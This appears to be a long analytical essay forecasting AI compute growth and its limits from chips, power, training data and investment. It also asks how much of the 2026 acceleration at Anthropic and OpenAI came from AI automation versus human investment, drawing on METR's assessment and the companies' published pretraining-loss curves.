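By contrast, an article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and meeting the demand that McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. For the next year or two, Epoch AI has the better evidence, since lenders did provide the money. But the loans depend on guarantees from a few rich companies, and one of those companies, Google's parent Alphabet, is on course to spend all its operating cash flow by early 2027. A loss of confidence in AI would hurt the developers and their guarantors at the same time.

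### Chips, power and construction

In 2026, money was easier to find than working data centres. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. A year earlier, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had warned that the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects this remark with similar ones from other executives.

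Prices also point to a shortage. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that renting a chip normally gets about 30% cheaper each year, but in early 2026 the price rose by 30% in four months. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here*, expects supply to improve when new factories open in 2028, and Intel's chief executive has also predicted no relief before then. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers still wanted more. Supply is growing, though, and the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

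Construction takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
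| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year of delay. These delays accumulate because investors will want to see what one system earns before they pay for one ten times larger. Epoch AI calculated that a developer whose computing stock was growing 2.2-fold a year would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2035 instead of 2030. The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and has since grown about threefold a year. The argument assumes that investors wait for results, but in 2026 many lent money before the data centers were built.

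A gigawatt-scale data centre still takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so projects already under way will determine most of the capacity available in late 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The largest in November 2026, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million. That is growth of about 2.2 times a year, slower than the recent rate of 3.3. However, Epoch AI's list is incomplete, and developers can spread one training run across several sites.

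In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit to bind. US power stations can generate about 1,200 gigawatts in total, so the difficulty is getting several gigawatts to one place. The most recent American power stations above three gigawatts took about five years to build. Developers can avoid that wait by using many sites, building gas or solar plants beside them, or buying land that already has a grid connection. Anthropic's building programme uses five sites from different developers, partly for this reason. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so grid delays have not yet stopped the largest projects.

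### Run length and training data

Developers have been making training runs longer by a factor of 1.4 each year. At some point it is better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose that these improve together at an instantaneous rate *g*, that a run uses whatever was available when it began, and that the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length L then achieves effective compute in proportion to:

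L × e^(−gL)

For a fixed budget and end date, a training run achieves the most effective compute when its length is 1/g, where g is the combined annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches the limit Epoch AI calculated, which had a range of 6 to 14 months. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

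If developers then added chips no faster than before, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit on how long training runs should last. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be under five months.

Text is a looser limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words. After allowing for quality, repetition, images and video, it expects developers to have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter. Putting that into the formula for training compute gives:

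training compute ≈ 6 × tokens × (tokens / 20) = 0.3 × tokens²

Ten times more compute needs only about three times more data. Epoch AI estimates that the available data would allow training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If the largest run is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and grows four to five times a year, it would reach the lower figure in the second half of 2028 and the upper one well into the 2030s. The estimate covers only pretraining data. Reinforcement learning instead needs tasks with checkable results, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how many such tasks developers can make.

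A more distant limit is the time signals take to pass through a network. A larger model has to do more calculations in sequence, and adding chips does not speed those up. Epoch AI estimated that this would cap training runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP on 2024 hardware.

### How much of the world's computing can one run use?

At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. With the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half, because those companies also need chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. These estimates are rough because they depend on how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running, which Epoch AI puts at 12 to 16 million.

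These shares include chips that serve customers and run experiments, so a single training run gets much less. Epoch AI found that the power used for AI was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. With that split, if a company with 15% of the world's computing put all its training capacity into one run, the run would use about 5% of the world's computing. In a more generous 2024 projection, Epoch AI supposed that the best-supplied company might have a third of the total and devote 80% of that to its largest run while the run lasted. A nine-month run would then use about 20% of the world's computing for a year.

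A training run on trend would use around 1% of the world's compute supply at the end of 2026, so that share could grow by a further 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before reaching these limits. If training compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year and the supply by 0.4, runs would reach the limits between early 2029 and early 2031. They would reach a 10% limit in early 2030, or in the second half of 2029 if hyperscalers' spending levels off as analysts expect. Flat spending therefore hardly changes when the slowdown comes, but it makes the slowdown much deeper. After the slowdown, training compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, compared with 2.5 if chip sales kept growing at their recent pace.

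The leading developers are already taking a larger share of the world's computing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's computing and expand a third faster than the world total, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

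Training also has to compete with paying customers for those chips. Demand for AI output may be growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to serve it grows 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The demand figure is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, each month of a huge training run will cost a company more and more in lost sales.

Once the leading developers can no longer grow faster than the industry, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. With price-performance improving 1.49 times a year, spending would have to rise 2.7 times a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to about $20 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. The human-investment baseline assumes no such speedup, so under it a slowdown is close to certain, at an uncertain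 date.

### The 2024 projection for 2030

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The 2030 run would need about six gigawatts of power. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 27 megawatts for a run one five-thousandth the size, but Epoch AI expected better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed for a run of a given size by a factor of 24.

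Two years later, the projection is holding up well. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the size of the largest training run expected in July 2025 if compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4. The projection allowed for single sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and the largest had reached about 1.1 gigawatts by spring 2026. Epoch AI found that hyperscalers' spending had quadrupled since GPT-4, in line with an earlier forecast.

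Training compute would have to grow by a factor of only about 2.7 a year to go from a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 to one of 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Hyperion alone, running for nine months, could do about 3.5 × 10^28 operations at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit. In the flat-spending table above, the 2030 run would take about 3% of that year's computing. So the projection could come true even if growth slows well before 2030.

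Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise predicts that the main trends will continue until 2030. It lists the most likely causes of a departure from those trends as a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of the research.

### Before about 2030, or much later

If compute grows quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, AI is more likely to reach any given milestone in the next few years than in a similar period later. Suppose a forecaster considers each of the next several orders of magnitude equally likely to contain the amount of compute that full automation needs. The chance of achieving full automation in any year is then proportional to the number of orders of magnitude developers cross that year, so halving the growth rate of effective compute halves the annual chance.

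*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. Another increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. Natural text would run out at about the time the slowdown begins. If AI had not reached the crucial capabilities by then, reaching them might take decades.

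That last step also assumes that training models to reason mostly brings out abilities they already have. The rapid gains in mathematics during 2026 make this less likely, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. The figure of 20 to 25 years counts only training compute. Developers would still improve their algorithms, although more slowly if experiments also depend on compute.

The main reply is that revenue from AI may fund its continued growth. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeded $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion a year in late 2028, as much as the world now spends annually on AI chips and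 data centres. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth far more than that, so investors would have strong reason to keep funding it during a takeoff.

A commenter on the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* finds it plausible that transformative AI will arrive when companies are already investing hundreds of billions and can't easily scale up faster, which would slow takeoff. But the commenter also notes that AI's economic value could grow faster as it nears human ability and draw in investment even faster than today, especially if that happens soon.

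Revenue largely addresses the worry about money, but it does much less to ease the physical limits. It cannot make a chip factory open two years sooner, and it depends on having chips to serve customers. Todd doubts that Anthropic's growth rate in early 2026 could last, because there is not enough computing power to supply it. Higher revenue would probably prevent the fall to 1.6-fold growth more easily than it would preserve fivefold growth.

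### Task length when compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* turns a slowdown in compute into a delay in capabilities. In its model, experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, and a model's time horizon depends on effective compute. The length of tasks that AI can do and the compute OpenAI used for research and training both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Given the model, this implies a simple rule:

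future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of compute / past growth of compute)

If compute grows half as fast, in orders of magnitude a year, the time horizon also grows half as fast, because training and algorithmic progress slow in the same proportion. An appendix adds human researchers to the model. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

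The rule holds only if time horizon follows a power law in training compute, meaning each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The researchers checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model balanced size and data. The gains showed signs of levelling off in the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

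The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The delays also grow if returns to compute are diminishing, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

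These dates are probably too late, because they are based on the time horizon doubling every seven months, and the recent pace has been closer to four. With faster growth, AI would pass more of these milestones before compute slowed, and the delays would be shorter.

### A slowdown halfway across the gap

The same reasoning applies to takeoff. Suppose the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude (OOMs). Training compute grows fivefold a year until developers are halfway across the gap, then twofold a year after that. Algorithms improve by 0.45 OOMs a year at first.

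1. In the first half, effective compute grows by 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 OOMs a year, so two OOMs take 1.7 years.
2. In the second half, training compute grows by only 0.30 OOM a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the total is 0.75, and two OOMs take 2.7 years.

Takeoff lasts 4.4 years instead of 3.5. It lasts longer if algorithms slow down too, either because some of their gains appear only in larger runs or because experiments need compute:

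| Algorithms after the slowdown | Effective compute, OOM per year | Second half | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve as before | 0.75 | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Half of their progress depends on scale | 0.62 | 3.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Slow in proportion to compute | 0.49 | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |

Even the most pessimistic row adds only 2.3 years. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a much deeper slowdown. If that happened and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow by 0.33 OOM a year, which is the average rate in Davidson's twelve-year simulation. The second half would take about six years and the whole takeoff nearly eight.

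In practice, the slowdown will come at some particular date, regardless of how much of the gap AI has crossed. Suppose takeoff began at the end of 2026 and growth in training compute slowed to twofold a year at the start of 2030. Developers would have crossed about 3.5 OOMs by then. If the gap were two OOMs, they would have finished in late 2028, before the slowdown. If it were four, they would finish in late 2030 or early 2031, less than a year later than without a slowdown. If it were eight, they would finish between 2036 and 2039 instead of at the end of 2033.

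## Can human investment explain the acceleration of 2026?

Human investment explains some of the acceleration of 2026, but probably not most of it. METR, which made the best-informed outside estimate, attributes about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If one objection to this estimate is right, AI's share falls to less than half. Another objection is that Anthropic was only catching up with something OpenAI had done in 2024. Most of the measurements that could settle the argument are confidential.

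A forecast without AI automation needs the rate at which effective compute would grow if only people did the work. Forecasters can now see only a total:

observed growth = growth from human investment + growth from AI's work

One way to estimate AI's part in the acceleration is to extend the old trend and credit AI with everything above it, but this also credits AI with any new human contribution. Another is to measure how much AI helps individual researchers and calculate how much that should speed up a company's progress, which requires assumptions about how research leads to better models.

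### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

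Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

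That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

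The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A LessWrong commenter tried intermediate versions of the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits the data quite well. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

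A jump brings every later milestone in takeoff forward by the same few months, while a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective guess, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

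The timing supports a mixed explanation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude can't have been leading much of the work when the acceleration began in October 2025, although researchers were already using it as an assistant.

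Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed it from the published text.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

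These redactions weaken the 80% figure much more than the doubling. Outsiders can at least debate the benchmark scores, and Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

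### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress. If they supplied half to two thirds of it and training compute stayed on trend, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
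2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and compute does not change, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. The researchers' speed-up must then be the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Several months into the acceleration, Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

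In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so they support Cotra's figure only weakly. People may be comparing how quickly they finish a task today with how long they remember it taking, and many of the tasks they now finish quickly may be ones they would not have done without the model.

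A calculation from computer code gives a much lower number. In July, METR (2026) published a note by its researcher Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The formula gives new and old lines of code equal value. But AI tends to write longer programs, and people are more likely to build things of little use when code is easy to produce. If useful output rose fourfold, the speed-up would be 2, but any help with reading, planning or analysis would raise it.

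The code figure is older than Cotra's, and AI improved in between, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 3 and 10. Another possibility is that Cotra's second step is wrong and Anthropic's compute for experiments did change.

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, because people who can program ten ideas a day need compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments.

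Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour. If compute stays fixed, software progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Each unit of compute also becomes worth 1.46 times as much, because there are more ideas to test on it. If the company can buy compute at a constant price, it should keep buying until compute has doubled too. The extra compute multiplies the pace by another 2^0.45, or 1.37, which makes progress twice as fast overall.

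On a logarithmic scale, AI therefore gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI. The result is 44% for AI itself, 36% for research compute and 20% for other factors.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. In 2026 chips were scarce, and a company that wanted more for experiments had to take them from customers or from training runs. If the price rises steeply, AI accounts for more of the joint effect. But by Tadepalli's calculation, AI would account for 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute. In that case Anthropic would have raised research compute by only about a quarter when the constant-price formula gives a doubling. Tadepalli finds it hard to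 believe that a company that argues about compute every month would have adjusted so little in a year.

The exponents also matter. METR's attribution would barely change if labour had an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.55. Tadepalli considers this implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests an exponent below 0.55. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, as some of the staff interviews suggest, AI's share stays under 75% even when the cost of compute rises fourfold with each doubling.

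Tadepalli's account also removes much of the gap between Cotra's calculation and Kwa's. If research compute grew in proportion to AI's help, algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast when researchers become 2.5 to 3 times as productive, so the productivity figure does not need to be squared. Kwa's 2.83 falls inside that range. The match could be luck, because the code figures are rough, and this calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Still, it makes a tenfold speed-up look less necessary.

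None of this establishes that Anthropic's research compute grew unusually fast. Tadepalli infers the growth from what a sensible company would do. One researcher told METR that the team was now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That shows compute was valuable, but a team that had just received much more of it might not have described it as a bottleneck.

### Does AI get the credit for the chips it made worth buying?

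METR and Tadepalli may disagree less than their percentages suggest. METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra research compute on the grounds that nobody would have bought that compute without AI. Tadepalli allows for this possibility.

Whether the chips count towards the human-investment baseline depends on why Anthropic bought them. If it would have bought them anyway, the baseline should include their contribution. If it bought them only because AI was generating more experiments than the company could run, a forecast without AI automation should leave them out. The second case seems more likely in Tadepalli's formula, since AI's effect on labour is the reason for buying more chips. The share to remove would then be closer to METR's 80% than to 44%, even if Tadepalli is right about what happened.

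Actual budgets were probably a mixture. Anthropic would have bought more research compute in 2026 even without AI researchers, because its revenue and access to credit were rising very quickly.

### Was Anthropic late to an older acceleration?

Nostalgebraist, who writes about AI, offers an explanation that requires neither AI labour nor extra experiments. In a late-2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist separates the capability trend by company. The pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models account for that change, and Anthropic's showed no such break at the time.

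Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and looks similar to OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling between two roughly straight lines. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so it was also faster afterwards and caught up. Each company sped up once, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were too weak then. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when Anthropic could simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

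METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since a sample that includes companies that had already sped up should show less acceleration. METR also lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Its view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with this explanation.

But a similar shape is weak evidence of a similar cause, because with so few models on each side of the break, many different histories would look like two straight lines. METR's evaluators also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI was sustaining the pace by October. Unless they misread that data, late adoption of reasoning explains the start of the acceleration better than its continuation. In 2027, a delayed switch to reasoning should leave Anthropic on its new straight line, while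 a growing contribution from AI should bend the line upwards.

### What each explanation does to a forecast

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages, which helps to connect these explanations with the baseline:

- **Capability to labour.** Better models supply more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of capability gains brought a very large increase in labour.
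- **Labour to research effort.** More labour produces more research even if compute does not keep pace. The evidence counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.
- **Research effort to capability.** More research produces better models. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from research getting easier.

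A forecast without automation leaves out the first stage and keeps the third. Davidson notes that if AI did not supply the extra labour, research must have become more productive, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a great deal. A lower estimate of AI's contribution therefore makes the human-only forecast faster.

The following table illustrates this for a case where effective compute used to grow by 1.15 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, that rate has since doubled, and the gap is four OOMs. Shares are on a logarithmic scale, so removing 80% of a doubling leaves growth at 2^0.2, or 1.15, times the earlier pace.

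| Explanation of the doubling | Share due to AI | Human-only pace, compared with before | Human-only takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused all of it | 100% | 1.0× | 3.5 years |
| METR's attribution | 80% | 1.15× | 3.0 years |
| Tadepalli's split, with compute counted as human | 44% | 1.47× | 2.4 years |
| Late adoption of reasoning methods | 0% | 2.0× | 1.7 years |

The times in the bottom rows are probably too short. They assume that whatever raised the human-only pace will continue to do so, but a larger research budget gives only a temporary boost unless it keeps growing faster than its old trend. The gains from reasoning methods might run out too. The table also assumes that if benchmark progress is twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast, but each OOM might instead now add more capability.

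### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second case is OpenAI, and the measure is how well its base models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026, gives results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase. The company kept that code out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure as a common basis for safety limits.

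The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token that comes next in the test text, so it falls as the model's predictions improve. METR fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rises by 2% a year at the first rate and by 17% a year at the second.

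This is surprising because a standard scaling law predicts that steady growth in effective compute will produce smaller and smaller improvements, since each order of magnitude removes a fixed *proportion* of the reducible loss.

Much of the sevenfold ratio comes from how little loss fell before the acceleration, so it doesn't show that effective compute started growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. If the first line starts in late 2022, it accounts for a total fall of about 0.07, and nine months on the second line would add 0.12. The average fall over the four years is then about 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is three times that.

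OpenAI's models improved greatly during the flat period, but through training other than pretraining. The clearest example, from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), is that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of that gain, which pretraining loss does not measure.

### Two years of research arriving at once

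One explanation for the break is that AI began to help OpenAI's researchers find better ways to pretrain. Human research alone could also explain it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. A model code-named Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the date of the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

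In gw's account, OpenAI applied the backlog of human research to one new base model, then used computing power it had accumulated in the meantime for a series of larger runs. Five or six months separate Spud from the base model that gw associates with GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for such a run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without insisting that it is what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

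The account agrees with Epoch AI's findings on OpenAI's training runs, including that OpenAI chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach about that loss a year before the break if it paid for a big enough run, so at least part of the later fall in loss was a return to a level it had already reached.

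But a backlog should eventually run out. METR plotted an unreleased OpenAI model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but did not use it in its fit. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, a two-year research backlog will become a poor explanation of the acceleration.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the published figures do not correct for longer tokens, which are harder to predict, they understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the whole curve. Training on more code could also lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase by more than it improves the model in general.

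METR later tried to explain why loss broke its trend in 2026 while the Epoch Capabilities Index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model can make up for a weaker base model by reasoning for longer. For example, capability could have risen steadily if longer reasoning produced most of the gains before 2026 and better pretraining produced most of them afterwards. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

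If that is right, the break in loss marks a change in *how* OpenAI makes progress, and a human-only forecast based on capability scores needs no adjustment. If gw is right, people did lower the loss quickly, but in a burst, so a forecaster should use the four-year average of about 0.05 a year, because neither the stalled years nor the catch-up is typical. If AI caused the break, the human-only rate would be lower, though probably not as low as 0.022, since OpenAI was not scaling up normally when that rate applied.

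### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss record on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shows loss falling over time at both companies. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for limits because it leaves out reinforcement learning. This omission is just as serious for measuring effective compute, because Davidson's framework counts better post-training as algorithmic efficiency. A forecast from loss alone would therefore miss some of the human contribution.

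Comparing two companies' curves helps distinguish the competing explanations. If AI everywhere became good enough in early 2026 to speed up pretraining research, both curves should bend at around the same time. If the cause was a backlog at OpenAI, only OpenAI's curve should bend.

Forecasters can compare the timing and shape of the companies' loss curves, but not their levels. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without improving the model. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their reported losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same test text.

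### Data that would decide between the explanations

| Data | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Research compute per quarter, apart from final training runs and serving customers | Did Anthropic's experiments get more compute than the old trend implied? |
| Number and experience of researchers | How much of the acceleration came from hiring? |
| When staff gained access to each internal model | Did progress speed up after better AI assistants arrived, or before? |
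| Start date and compute of each pretraining run | Did OpenAI scale up late and then catch up? |
| Old and new training methods compared at the same compute | How much of the fall in loss came from algorithms? |
| Spending on reinforcement learning for each model | Did Anthropic adopt large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI? |

METR saw some of this at Anthropic, including the dates when most employees got access to a new model. dprkay warns that these dates must be interpreted carefully. Researchers take time to learn what a new model can do, and a better pretraining idea may take months to reach a finished model, so an acceleration that begins as soon as employees get a new model is more likely to have an earlier cause.

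Anthropic proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI leads, and how well people oversee AI agents. The compute figures would test Tadepalli's argument most directly, provided that companies reported experiments separately. The share of research led by AI is a less reliable guide, because it could rise with little effect on the pace of progress if AI ran thousands of experiments that nobody would previously have thought worth running.

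A company could also run an experiment by randomly choosing some research projects to go without AI for a few months. Giving the projects with and without AI the same compute would measure what AI labour adds by itself. Letting teams request as much compute as they could use would show whether AI also leads people to buy more chips.
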